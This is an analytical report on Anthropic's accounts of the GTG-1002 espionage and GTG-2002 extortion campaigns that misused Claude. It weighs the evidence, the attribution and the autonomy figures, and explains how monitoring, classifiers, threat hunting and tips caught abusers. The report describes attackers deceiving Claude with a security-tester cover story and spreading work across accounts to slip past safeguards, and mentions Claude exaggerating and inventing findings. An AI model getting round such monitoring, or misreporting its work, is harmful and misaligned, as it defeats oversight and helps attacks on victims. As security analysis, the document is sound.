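Toby Murray, a computer-security researcher at the University of Melbourne, objected in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of a break-in, such as the attacker's network addresses or the fingerprints of its files. Investigators often publish them, and an organisation that finds the same traces in its own records can infer that the same campaign hit it too. A company that feared it was among the 30 targets could not use Anthropic's report to check. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese state-sponsored spying.

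Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint. According to CyberScoop, he added that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing defences could detect them. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist who writes as djnn wanted to know which tools the group had used, what it had taken and how defenders could recognise an AI agent in their networks.

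Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. There is a case for sharing them privately, because attackers also read these reports and could learn from a published list which machines to abandon. The group must have known by November that it had been noticed, because Anthropic had banned the accounts it found in September, but it may not have known which of its machines investigators had identified or which victims Anthropic had warned. That was a reasonable ground for not publishing the indicators in November 2025, but it gets weaker as time passes.

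Some indicators would have been of limited help because, as Beaumont pointed out, the tools were ordinary. The fingerprint of a common network scanner would also turn up at any organisation that had hired legitimate testers. The attackers' network addresses would have been more useful.

Other companies have published more. The Stack pointed to the security firm Volexity, which in October 2025 released indicators for a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models. Volexity acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI, so it inferred this from the whole pattern of the attacks, including the group's nonsensical decisions. Anthropic could see the use of AI directly but had to infer part of the attacks, which might explain why it had fewer indicators. It still had enough to share some with its partners.

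Confidentiality is a stronger defence for leaving the victims unnamed. A hospital or a chemical company could suffer further attacks or lawsuits if Anthropic announced the break-in, and the victim would normally decide whether to disclose it. Still, Anthropic could have reported how many organisations had confirmed an intrusion without naming any. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the successful break-ins but did not explain how. Since Claude sometimes claimed access it didn't have, it matters whether the victims confirmed the intrusions or Anthropic relied on its own logs.

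### The attribution to China

The first version of the full report stated as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but gave no evidence. Klein and Graham later supplied some.

Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored attackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham also cited the network the group used to hide its location, and said the operators took lunch breaks at the usual times in China.

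The working hours are weak evidence because China shares its time zone with several other countries, and an impostor could imitate them. A holiday is more specific, but neither Klein nor Graham named one, and Klein mentioned only a single holiday, while Graham's later testimony referred to "Chinese national holidays". The choice of targets doesn't narrow down the suspects much either, because many intelligence services would be interested in technology companies and foreign governments.

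The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the best evidence. If the group used servers that investigators had already tied to Chinese state operations, an outsider would have found that hard to fake. But Anthropic has published less about the overlap than about any of the other evidence. Klein said he could not disclose everything, and publishing the overlap could show the group which mistakes to avoid. Without those details, nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can test the attribution.

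Some critics found the choice of Claude suspicious. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have built something in-house, where no American company would be watching. She suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. The Grugq, a pseudonymous security researcher quoted in The Stack, asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

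Graham told Congress that the group used an American model because it was the best available, and that limits on China's access to advanced chips had helped keep it the best. That is plausible for 2025, but Saade's theory is hard to reconcile with the group's efforts to hide, which according to Graham included using many accounts and routing traffic through a network it controlled.

The Chinese government offered only a general denial. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

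### What Anthropic corrected

Anthropic changed its account twice within days of publication. The first change, on 14 November, corrected the peak request rate in its shorter announcement, which had overstated the rate roughly a thousandfold. The full report gave the lower rate, so the error probably arose when someone summarised the report.

The second change, in a changelog entry of 17 November, was to the attribution in the full report. In the announcement, Anthropic had assessed "with high confidence" that China was responsible, wording that allows for error, but the full report had left out that qualification. Graham used the more careful wording before Congress in December.

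To its credit, Anthropic disclosed both corrections. But the errors suggest that it did not check the two texts carefully against each other, and at least one mismatch remained. In the full report, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, whereas in the announcement they told Claude that it worked for one. The difference hardly affects the story, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of any one sentence.

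### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic's best-known figure has the same problem. In the full report, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of "tactical operations", but in the announcement it carried out 80 to 90% of the whole campaign. PC Gamer pointed out the difference at the time in *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Graham's written testimony gives the figure as a share of the campaign's tasks, and his spoken statement gives it as a share of the work that had previously required humans. Anthropic did not define the unit in any of these four accounts.

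The two timed examples show how much the human share of the work depends on whether it is measured in time or in steps. In the exploitation example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator's share of the combined time was between about 1% and 14%. The same calculation works for the database example. Both examples also list the steps that each side performed, so the share can be calculated from those instead.

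| Unit | Exploitation example: human share | Database example: human share |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Under 1% to about 14% | About 1% to 14% |
| Listed steps | 2 of 16, or 12.5% | 2 of 11, or about 18% |

Claude performed 87.5% of the steps in one example and about 82% in the other, both within Anthropic's range. Counting steps would also fit Graham's description of the remaining 10 to 20% as tasks in which people reviewed Claude's output and directed it. Anthropic may have counted something like this, but the match may be a coincidence, since whoever wrote the examples chose how finely to divide the steps. "Enumerates services" and "approves exploitation" each count as one step, although the second is a much more important decision.

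Neither measure includes building the framework. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets and that people spent half an hour on each. The human share of the time would be about 5%. If two programmers had also spent a total of 320 hours building the framework, the human share would be about 53%, and it would fall each time the group reused the framework. Anthropic's figure may fairly describe the work of running the attacks and still be a poor guide to the work needed before the group could run them.

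Anthropic wrote that its analysis of tempo, request volumes and activity patterns "confirms" the estimate. The request rate shows that a program was driving Claude, but not who made the important choices. The stated peak may also have been brief, since 5,000 requests at two per second would take about 42 minutes. The logs also leave out any checking the operators did by hand, so they probably understate the human share.

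Anthropic also reported that far more data went into Claude than text came out, and took this to confirm that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people. That may be right, but ordinary programming with Claude Code can produce the same imbalance, because the harness resends the earlier conversation to the model at every step.

Even a precise percentage wouldn't show which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway, a question Easterly raised in comments reported by CyberScoop. If Claude starts a scanner that checks a thousand machines, it's unclear how much of that work should be credited to Claude. Graham offered the 80 to 90% as an example of how Claude had done the work of ten people, but a share of tasks can't be converted into a number of people without knowing how long each task would have taken them.

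The figure is best read as a rough estimate that Claude carried out most of the individual steps in the attacks. It can't support a comparison with another campaign or show that people were only 10 to 20% necessary.

### Whether Claude could have done it

Some critics doubted that Claude could do this much. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. PC Gamer quoted him asking why the models give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense.

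Anthropic's 90% figure, however, is the share of the work that Claude did, not a success rate. Much of that work failed, and most of the targets were never breached. The framework also gave the attackers an advantage over an ordinary user. *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, from AI Risk Explorer, describes tests of Incalmo, a toolkit that helps language models carry out network attacks. Models using it fully compromised five of ten test networks and partly compromised four more, but failed almost completely without it. Tentler's experience and Anthropic's account could therefore both be accurate.

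CyberScoop mentioned another precedent from earlier in 2025, when New York University researchers used a similar framework with a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. These experiments make the espionage campaign technically plausible but don't confirm that it happened. A test network also has no security team trying to remove the intruder.

Other sceptics accepted that AI had sped up the work but disputed how much this mattered. Bob Rudis, a vice-president at the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, argued in remarks quoted by PC Gamer that the case showed familiar trends and would lower labour costs for a tiny fraction of attackers. Beaumont saw nothing new in the techniques. Graham conceded this to Congress, and Anthropic's claim was about scale and autonomy more than new methods. Rudis's forecast about how few attackers would benefit is harder to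 assess from one campaign, and he made it in late 2025, when models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supported Anthropic's account. It treated the campaign as a notable step, although it called the operation's actual impact unknown. It also described the targets as well defended, but Anthropic had published nothing about their defences. IAPS had no evidence of its own about the campaign, so its agreement is an informed reading of Anthropic's report and doesn't confirm it.

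### What Anthropic had to gain

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. According to The Stack, he told US senator Chris Murphy that the senator was being manipulated by people seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit themselves. Meta had released open models, so LeCun had an interest in the argument too.

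Anthropic did use the case in its lobbying. Graham cited it in Congress to argue for government testing of AI models, better sharing of threat information and continued limits on chip exports to China. He didn't ask for restrictions on open models, so the hearing doesn't support LeCun's more specific charge. But an attack by the Chinese state supports the argument for export controls better than an attack by unknown criminals would, which is another reason to want the evidence for the attribution.

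The publicity was also good for Anthropic's business. The company recommended that security teams use AI for defence, which it sells, and Graham told Congress that the attackers had chosen Claude because it represented "the state-of-the-art". The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, claimed that its Opus model could find complex software flaws with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan found that the model appeared to have invented both a flaw and its fix, and Clinton said he had written for a non-expert audience.

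There are also reasons to believe Anthropic's account. The company admitted that attackers had got round its safeguards and used its product to break into companies and government agencies. A company seeking publicity could have chosen a less embarrassing subject. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude made up results and that most of the attacks failed, which made the story less dramatic. Inventing the campaign would have been risky, because Anthropic said it had notified the authorities, the victims and competing AI companies, any of whom could have contradicted it.

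Anthropic had little reason to fabricate the campaign, but good reason to present it as unprecedented and highly autonomous. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the attacks took place, but to be more sceptical of Anthropic's claims about how little the humans did.

### The House hearing

On 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated the main claims about the espionage case in a letter inviting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. The letter adds little independent confirmation, because eleven of its twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's own report and the twelfth cites the Wall Street Journal article, for which Anthropic was a main source.

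Graham testified under oath on 17 December in Amodei's place. His statements carry somewhat more weight than a blog post because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. His written testimony also contained the fullest public explanation of the attribution to China, but the committee did little to test it.

No member asked Graham how Anthropic had calculated the 80 to 90% figure, how it knew which attacks had succeeded, or how it had ruled out other culprits. Members did ask about the delay before detection and whether software or a person had noticed the campaign, but most of the discussion was about chips, immigration, data centres and defence. Some members made stronger claims than Anthropic had, which Graham's written testimony did not support. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, described attacks with "little to no human interaction", and Seth Magaziner called the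 campaign an attack on the United States.

The hearing did not establish which authority had received Anthropic's evidence, or whether any had checked it, though two exchanges came close to the question. Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, because he wanted to thank its staff. Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. Dale Strong then asked what the department and CISA could see of such incidents, and Graham said he was not familiar with that. The printed record includes only one later question to Graham, about quantum computing.

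The committee could also have sought confirmation from another witness. Graham testified that Anthropic had taken steps to share technical indicators with other leading AI developers. Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president responsible for security engineering, was testifying beside him, but nobody asked whether Google had received the indicators or found the same group using its services.

### The indicators of September 2026

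Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 partly answered Murray and Beaumont by including indicators of compromise for several new cases, but the complaint persisted. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quoted an X user who accused Anthropic of making more claims that nobody could verify and the media of repeating them.

Other organisations can now partly check the cases with indicators by searching their own records for the same traces. No outside party appears to have publicly confirmed any of the cases by early October 2026, but the report was then only about a month old. A match could show that a particular machine had attacked an organisation, but the evidence of what Claude had done would still be in Anthropic's logs.

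## What did the monitoring catch, and what set it off?

Anthropic has disclosed little about how it found either campaign. In the espionage case, an automated system flagged the activity, but Anthropic hasn't named the system or explained what triggered it. In the extortion case, the evidence suggests that analysts found the operation through their own search, without an alert.

### How Anthropic noticed the two campaigns

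According to Anthropic's November report, the operators in the espionage case posed as security testers and avoided detection long enough to launch the campaign, but eventually "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This suggests that persistent activity, rather than any single request, led to the group's detection. Anthropic's brief explanation leaves open whether it was counting requests, following one account over several days or adding up many weak warnings.

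Graham wrote in his testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic has several systems for detecting suspicious activity, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, and that "one of these systems triggered an immediate human investigation" into the campaign. A YARA rule describes a pattern of text or code, and any file that contains the pattern sets off an alert. Security analysts normally use these rules to recognise known malware. Anthropic presumably applies them to the text and files that pass through Claude.

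The two statements are easier to reconcile if the system was a classifier. A YARA rule needs only one match, so a longer campaign just gives it more chances to match. A long run of moderate classifier scores can justify a closer look even if no single score would. But Graham's list wasn't exhaustive, and the automated summaries of account activity that Anthropic uses against cyber misuse would fit the phrase "sustained nature" just as well. Klein doesn't mention the trigger in his interview with CyberScoop.

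Anthropic has a reason to be vague, since a group that knew which system had caught GTG-1002 could try to stay below its threshold. But the vagueness also means outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could expect to repeat the detection or was partly lucky.

In the August report's chapter on GTG-2002, the extortion case, Anthropic does not say what triggered the detection. The best clue is in a later case about a Chinese group that used Claude against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases, where Anthropic wrote, "Like with the first case, this actor was identified through ad hoc threat hunting". GTG-2002 is the first case in the report, so the remark probably refers to it. Threat hunting means searching data for signs of an attacker without waiting for an alarm, and "ad hoc" suggests a one-off search rather than a routine check.

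Anthropic's response also suggests that its "standard safety enforcement pipeline" didn't catch GTG-2002. The company started work on a classifier for this kind of activity and added another detection method so that the pipeline would capture similar behaviour. Anthropic hasn't disclosed what made the analysts look. It could have been a tip, a spike in an account's activity or a hunch.

### Four meanings of "caught"

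When Anthropic writes that it "detected", "identified" or "disrupted" an operation, it may have blocked a single request, flagged an account as suspicious, recognised the operation as a whole or prevented an intrusion. Any of these can happen without the others.

A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report shows that refusing a request may do little to stop an operation. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic was using Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station. He asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and Claude refused. He switched to claims from anonymous sources and carried on. Anthropic identified the operation after a tip from an outside group.

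Monitoring can also flag an account before anyone recognises the operation behind it. In its shorter announcement of the espionage case, Anthropic wrote that it first detected "suspicious activity" and that a later investigation showed this to be an espionage campaign. Graham testified that the group had spread its work over many accounts and used separate instances of Claude for parts of the attacks on different targets. A flag on one of these accounts would have exposed only part of the campaign, and investigators would have had to find the rest.

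| Meaning of "caught" | Extortion (GTG-2002) | Espionage (GTG-1002) |
|---|---|---|
| A request blocked | None reported | None reported |
| An account flagged | Probably found by analysts, not flagged by software | Yes, by an automated system |
| The operation recognised as a whole | Yes, but after it had potentially affected at least 17 organisations | Yes, during the investigation that followed the flag |
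| An intrusion prevented | None reported | None reported, and a handful had succeeded |

The first row may understate what the safeguards did. Anthropic wrote in November that the operators "had to convince Claude" to take part, which could mean that it refused some early requests. But neither report gives an example or a count of refusals.

The last row is harder to interpret. Most of GTG-1002's targets escaped a break-in, but Anthropic didn't credit its monitoring with saving any of them. The bans in both cases probably stopped some later attacks. To count an attack as prevented, though, Anthropic would need to know that the group was planning or carrying it out, that the ban ended it, and that the group didn't complete it by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic could establish the first and perhaps the second from its own logs, but it would need evidence from the target for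 the third.

The public evidence suggests that Anthropic came to understand each campaign as a whole only after attackers had used Claude inside victims' networks.

### Other ways Anthropic has found abusers

The August report also describes an earlier catch, from October 2024, when North Korean hackers opened four Claude accounts. The hackers were part of a campaign known as Contagious Interview, in which they approach software developers with fake job offers and give them coding tests that contain malware. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately. The hackers abandoned the other two without sending Claude any prompts.

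This is the clearest success in the report, but it kept the hackers off Claude without stopping their campaign. They went on to develop new malware and compromised more than 140 victims around the world, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. Anthropic claimed only that the bans had "potentially" kept the group from using Claude to improve its work.

Anthropic caught the accounts because the hackers used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already linked to the campaign. This check could therefore flag the accounts before there was any conversation to read. It depends on other organisations having investigated the same attackers and shared their findings, and it fails if the attackers use an address that nobody has reported. Critics had wanted Anthropic to publish its own indicators from the espionage campaign, and this case gives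 a practical reason to do so, since Anthropic had benefited from indicators that others made public.

GTG-1002 got accounts and used them even though, as Klein told CyberScoop, its infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier Chinese attackers. Perhaps analysts could see the overlap only when they studied the network closely, or perhaps the lists that Anthropic checked didn't include the shared infrastructure. The group also hid its origin, so a simple comparison of addresses may have missed the overlap.

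Outside information was even more important in the case of North Korea's remote workers, who used false identities to get jobs at foreign technology companies and sent their pay home to the regime. Anthropic discovered many of their accounts through public reporting, then found more through private exchanges of intelligence. Their conversations alone would have been hard to distinguish from those of millions of honest programmers. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming and scripting, and 10% was preparing for job interviews. The fraud lay in who the workers were and where the money went, so Anthropic needed someone else to identify at least some of them first.

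Anthropic found another abuser, a Russian-speaking malware developer, with Clio, a tool that analyses patterns in the use of Claude while protecting users' privacy. Finding misuse this way requires no outside information, but the misuse has to leave a recognisable pattern in the conversations. Malware built to avoid detection leaves a clearer pattern than website code does.

By 2026, tips were coming from more than one source. The one about the Central African operation came from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic says their reporting prompted its internal review and independently confirmed who was involved. The tip was possible because the operation was by then broadcasting daily on FM radio. Outsiders could hear the output and trace the people behind it, which is much harder to do with secret espionage.

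A tip from OpenAI, a competitor, led Anthropic to a person in Kenya who was generating political posts in batches of 50 and passing them off as spontaneous public opinion. OpenAI had seen a banned user return to its service. Such a tip can expose an operation that has no visible victims yet, but only if the same people use both companies' models and the companies share what they know.

The September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and says how Anthropic found each one. Anthropic credited its own investigations in five cases, its "internal detections" in two and outside tips in two. These counts are only a rough guide, because Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples and an investigation may itself have started with an automated alert. Still, people following leads appear to have remained important a year after the 2025 campaigns. The report gives no comparable explanation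 for the hacking operations it describes.

### What Anthropic did after the alarm

After monitoring flagged the espionage campaign, Anthropic's staff spent ten days investigating what kind of operation it was and how far it extended. During that time, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them.

A group that loses an account learns that someone has noticed and can move its work elsewhere or destroy evidence. If the company waits, it can watch the group and find more of its accounts, but the attacks on real organisations continue. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them to limit the harm, which meant giving up some of the chance to observe the group. It hasn't reported how many accounts it banned or whether the group opened new ones in response.

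During the same ten days, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and passed information to the authorities as it became useful. The order of these steps and the number of organisations warned aren't public. The warnings mattered because the bans could not remove intruders already inside a victim's network.

Anthropic's threat-intelligence team used Claude "extensively" to analyse the enormous amount of data from the investigation. This makes sense, because the attackers had produced far more text than a small team could read in ten days. But Claude had exaggerated and invented findings for the attackers, and it could make similar mistakes for the investigators. The investigators were more able than the attackers to catch these mistakes, because they could compare each of Claude's claims with the original conversation. Anthropic hasn't described how it checked the results.

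Less is public about the extortion case. Anthropic's report mentions the bans and the sharing of indicators, but not any notice to the victims. Those who had received a ransom note already knew about the theft, but an organisation might not have known if the operator had stolen its data and not yet demanded money.

### What the developer's logs add

A victim's logs record activity on its own machines, such as who logged in, from which address, and which files they opened. If an intruder uses a stolen password, the entry may look like an ordinary employee's login. GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets would each have had their own logs, and no target's logs would have shown that the same group was attacking the others.

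Anthropic could use its logs to connect these attacks because the instructions for all of them passed through its service. The logs also held the notes Claude kept for the operators, which a victim could use as a list of passwords to change and machines to inspect. The victim would have to check each entry, since some of the passwords Claude reported were false, but that is quicker than starting without a list.

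The logs are also better evidence of an attacker's intentions. A company can see that someone has copied its payroll database without knowing what the thief plans to do with it. The "profit plans" from the extortion case listed options rather than decisions, but a victim would learn from them whom else to warn.

The developer's logs sometimes include targets that the attackers have not reached yet. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations across a Russian espionage group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations. An organisation that appears only in the planning will find nothing in its own logs. A warning at that stage could prevent an intrusion, although Anthropic doesn't report that one did in this case.

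The same report makes a similar point about propaganda. A social media company usually sees an influence operation once the posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see people planning it and writing the material. How much warning this gives depends on the operation. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform while the project was in its pilot stage, and found no evidence that its customers had used the later stages against real people. There was much less time with the Russian-speaking malware developer. According to Anthropic, samples of his malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

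The account details in a developer's logs can also belong to someone other than the attacker. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media organisations. For a month he ran the campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude and bill the customer's account. Anthropic found that he had mixed his traffic with that of the keys' real owners. Because the account details were theirs, investigators had to identify him from what he was asking Claude to do.

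## How late did detection come?

Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign no more than two weeks after the first attack it could confirm. It has not published a similar figure for the extortion campaign, and its statements about when it found that operation are hard to reconcile.

Four intervals matter in each case. The first runs from initial misuse to detection. The other three start at detection and end at containment (the removal of all the operation's known access to Claude), the warning of victims, and publication.

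| | Extortion (GTG-2002) | Espionage (GTG-1002) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first misuse | Unknown | Unknown |
| Date of detection | June 2025, day unknown | Mid-September 2025, day unknown |
| First misuse to detection | Unknown, possibly more than three months | Unknown; at most two weeks from the first confirmed attack |
| Detection to containment | Unknown; the bans came before 27 August | About ten days, if Anthropic found every account |
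| Detection to notice of victims | Unknown; Anthropic reported no notice | Within about ten days; number of victims told unknown |
| Detection to publication | 58 to 87 days (published 27 August) | About 59 days (published 13 November) |

### Two weeks from an uncertain start

In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said Anthropic had detected the espionage campaign "within 2 weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity". Since detection came in mid-September, that activity began around 1 September at the earliest. The printed transcript of his spoken statement splits and garbles the same sentence.

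The misuse may have started earlier. Before attacking anyone, the group had to open accounts, find a cover story that would work on Claude, and build and test its framework. Klein said the framework took a lot of human labour, so the preparation probably lasted more than a few days. It isn't public whether the operators used Claude for any of this preparation. The word "confirmed" also doesn't rule out earlier attacks that Anthropic suspected but could not prove.

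At the hearing, Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that Anthropic "ultimately did detect and disrupt the attack", then described how the group had hidden its origin, split up its work and deceived the model. He didn't dispute the two-week figure, but he gave no date for the group's first use of Claude, either then or in his later written answer to the committee.

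Anthropic's retention rules allow a partial check on whether the attacks began in early September. If the accounts were on standard commercial terms, the company could have searched up to 30 days of conversations, back to about mid-August. Those would include roughly two weeks of earlier records in which it confirmed no attack, which would make the early September start more believable. If the group had deleted its conversations or used accounts without retention, Anthropic would have had much less to search.

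The ten days after detection are better documented, though not day by day. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, so it may have banned some on the first day and others on the tenth. Counting from the first confirmed attack, the group could have had access to Claude for up to 24 days, or longer if Anthropic missed an account. The company hasn't said whether it found more accounts later.

Anthropic also warned affected organisations during those ten days, but has not said when. The difference between a warning on the second day and one on the ninth matters a good deal to a company with an intruder in its network. Organisations outside Anthropic's private sharing arrangements did not learn of the campaign until 13 November.

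### When did Anthropic find the extortionist?

In its November report, Anthropic dated the discovery of the extortion case to June 2025. But in its 27 August report, it wrote that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations "in just the last month". That month, counted back from publication, began in late July, well after the discovery.

Most likely, someone at Anthropic wrote the account soon after the discovery and nobody updated the phrase before publication. The attacks on the 17 organisations would then date from about May or June. Anthropic would have published the case roughly two to three months after finding it, similar to the two months it took with the espionage case.

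Anthropic may have noticed the operator in June but not banned him until later in the summer. In that case, he could have attacked some or all of the 17 organisations after the company first knew about him. Anthropic has published nothing that rules this out. It gave no date for the bans and described the operation only as "recently disrupted".

The June date could also be a mistake. Anthropic corrected two other errors in its November texts within days of publication but did not change this date, which is weak evidence that it is correct.

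The start date of the operation is also unclear. Gizmodo reported that it lasted over three months. If those months ended with the discovery in June, the operator began in March or earlier, and Anthropic took more than three months to notice him. If they ended in August, he began in May or earlier, and Anthropic could have noticed him within weeks but taken much longer to remove him. Either way, he had access to Claude Code for more than three months, provided Gizmodo's figure is right and he used it throughout.

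### What the attackers already had

Anthropic has published totals for each campaign but no figures as of the day it detected them, so some of the harm may have come between detection and the last ban. Still, the monitoring system flagged the espionage group because its attacks had gone on for some time, and the extortionist had probably done much of his work before anyone went looking for him.

The extortionist had stolen data and delivered ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Even if Anthropic had noticed him the day he delivered a note, an investigation as long as the one in September would have ended well after the deadline.

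The espionage group had broken into a handful of organisations and stolen data. Anthropic believes the group also handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. If so, it had already finished gathering intelligence in at least some networks. Anthropic hasn't dated these handovers, and some may have happened during the ten days of bans.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual study by Google's incident-response firm, found that when one group breaks into a network and a second group takes over, the median time between the break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The groups now often arrange the handover in advance. These were criminal partnerships, and a state agency may work more slowly. But a developer that needs days to recognise a campaign can't count on acting before a handover.

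A ban does not undo this harm, because the attackers keep the files and passwords they have stolen. An extortionist can still negotiate by email. In one of the simulated ransom notes Anthropic published, the operator threatens to send the victim's files to regulators, competitors and newspapers, which would not require Claude. The notes Claude had kept for the espionage group would also have been useful to someone working by hand or with another company's model.

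Only the victim can remove an intruder from its network, and a warning from the developer just starts that work. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified beside Graham, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of known weaknesses in network edge devices, which connect an organisation to the internet. The median repair took 32 days, according to the figures he cited from the telecoms company Verizon. These devices include VPN gateways, which the extortionist had scanned for weaknesses.

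### How much could fit into ten days?

The two timed examples in Anthropic's November report give a rough idea of what an attacker can do when detection is delayed. Together, exploiting a weakness and extracting a database are a shortened version of a complete theft.

| | Claude's time | Operator's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 62 to 250 minutes |
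| Database extraction | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 125 to 380 minutes |
| Both | 3 to 10 hours | 7 to 30 minutes | 187 to 630 minutes |

One sequence of both tasks therefore takes between about 3 and 10.5 hours (187 to 630 minutes). If Claude had worked through targets one after another without a pause, it could have completed roughly 23 to 77 sequences in the ten days between detection and the end of the investigation.

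This is an upper bound on exposure for one line of work. Anthropic banned accounts throughout the ten days, so the group's capacity presumably shrank. The calculation also assumes that every attempt succeeds, but most of the real ones failed.

The operators' working hours would have lowered the figure further, because each sequence needs two human approvals. Klein described a nine-to-six weekday schedule, which leaves about eight working hours a day after a lunch break. Ten consecutive days include six to eight weekdays, or 48 to 64 working hours. If Claude had stopped whenever the operators did, one line of work could have completed about 5 to 21 sequences in that time. Claude could have continued overnight until it needed the next approval, so a realistic maximum lies between this range and the earlier one.

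The bound is too low in another respect, because the framework ran several attacks in parallel. Three attacks running without a pause would triple the bound.

By the same arithmetic, two weeks of uninterrupted work before detection would have allowed time for about 32 to 108 sequences, and Anthropic has reported no bans in that period. Detecting the campaign a day earlier would have left time for about two to eight fewer sequences in each line of work. This daily figure is a better guide to the value of faster detection than the totals, because it doesn't depend on when the campaign began.

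### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Security firms measure a similar delay, called dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside a victim's network before anyone detects them. The median was 14 days in the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before, so Anthropic's two weeks look about average.

But the overall median combines very different attackers. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the findings by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), describes a divergence between criminals who want an immediate effect and spies who want to stay as long as possible. The median dwell time for espionage was 122 days. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden entry point that attackers install on network equipment, the average was 393 days. Detecting an espionage campaign in two weeks looks quick by comparison.

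The two measurements are only loosely comparable because they start and stop at different events. Dwell time runs from when an intruder enters a particular network until that intrusion is discovered. Anthropic's two weeks ran from the first confirmed attack on any target, which may have been a scan or a failed attempt, until Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its own service. If the group broke into a company on the twelfth day, it had been inside for about two days when Anthropic noticed. If nobody warned that company, or if another team had taken over the access, the company's dwell time continued after Anthropic's measurement stopped.

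Both measurements also leave out attacks that nobody detected. Mandiant's figures come only from intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant then investigated. Anthropic's figure comes from a single campaign that it caught and chose to make public.

Anthropic's August report describes a much slower case. The Chinese group used Claude against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases for nine months, according to Anthropic, and appears to have broken into major providers. Some of those months may have come after Anthropic found the group, since the company wrote that it had added monitoring after its analysis and didn't mention a ban. Even so, the case is a reason not to treat two weeks as Anthropic's normal speed.

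### Late for the theft, perhaps early for the victims

Rob T. Lee is the head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, he called two weeks "actually fast" given how hard the campaign was to detect. But he thought the real problem was how fast the attack moved relative to detection, because an AI system had been free to attack 30 targets for those two weeks.

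Lee overstated the speed of the attack. He repeated the figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had corrected a month before the hearing. He also relied on tests in which automated tools took control of a system in about a minute, while Claude needed hours for each stage in Anthropic's examples. His argument still holds, though, because a theft that takes 3 to 10.5 hours ends long before detection that takes two weeks. Even an attacker ten times slower would have time for several thefts.

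The case for calling the detection early depends on Anthropic having noticed before the victims did, which is plausible for the espionage campaign. Spies try not to be seen, and Mandiant found that organisations were the first to detect an intrusion in only 52% of its cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%. Anthropic could have been such an outsider, and it has not credited any victim with raising the alarm.

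Lee gives another reason a developer might notice first: some of the early work took place inside the AI system, where the targets' security teams could not see it. This is true of researching a weakness and writing code to exploit it, but less true of reconnaissance, because a scan has to reach the target's machines and may leave traces in their records. Some of the targets may have noticed the scans and shut the group out, which would help to explain why most of the attacks failed. Anthropic hasn't reported what any of the targets knew when it contacted them, and no member of Congress asked.

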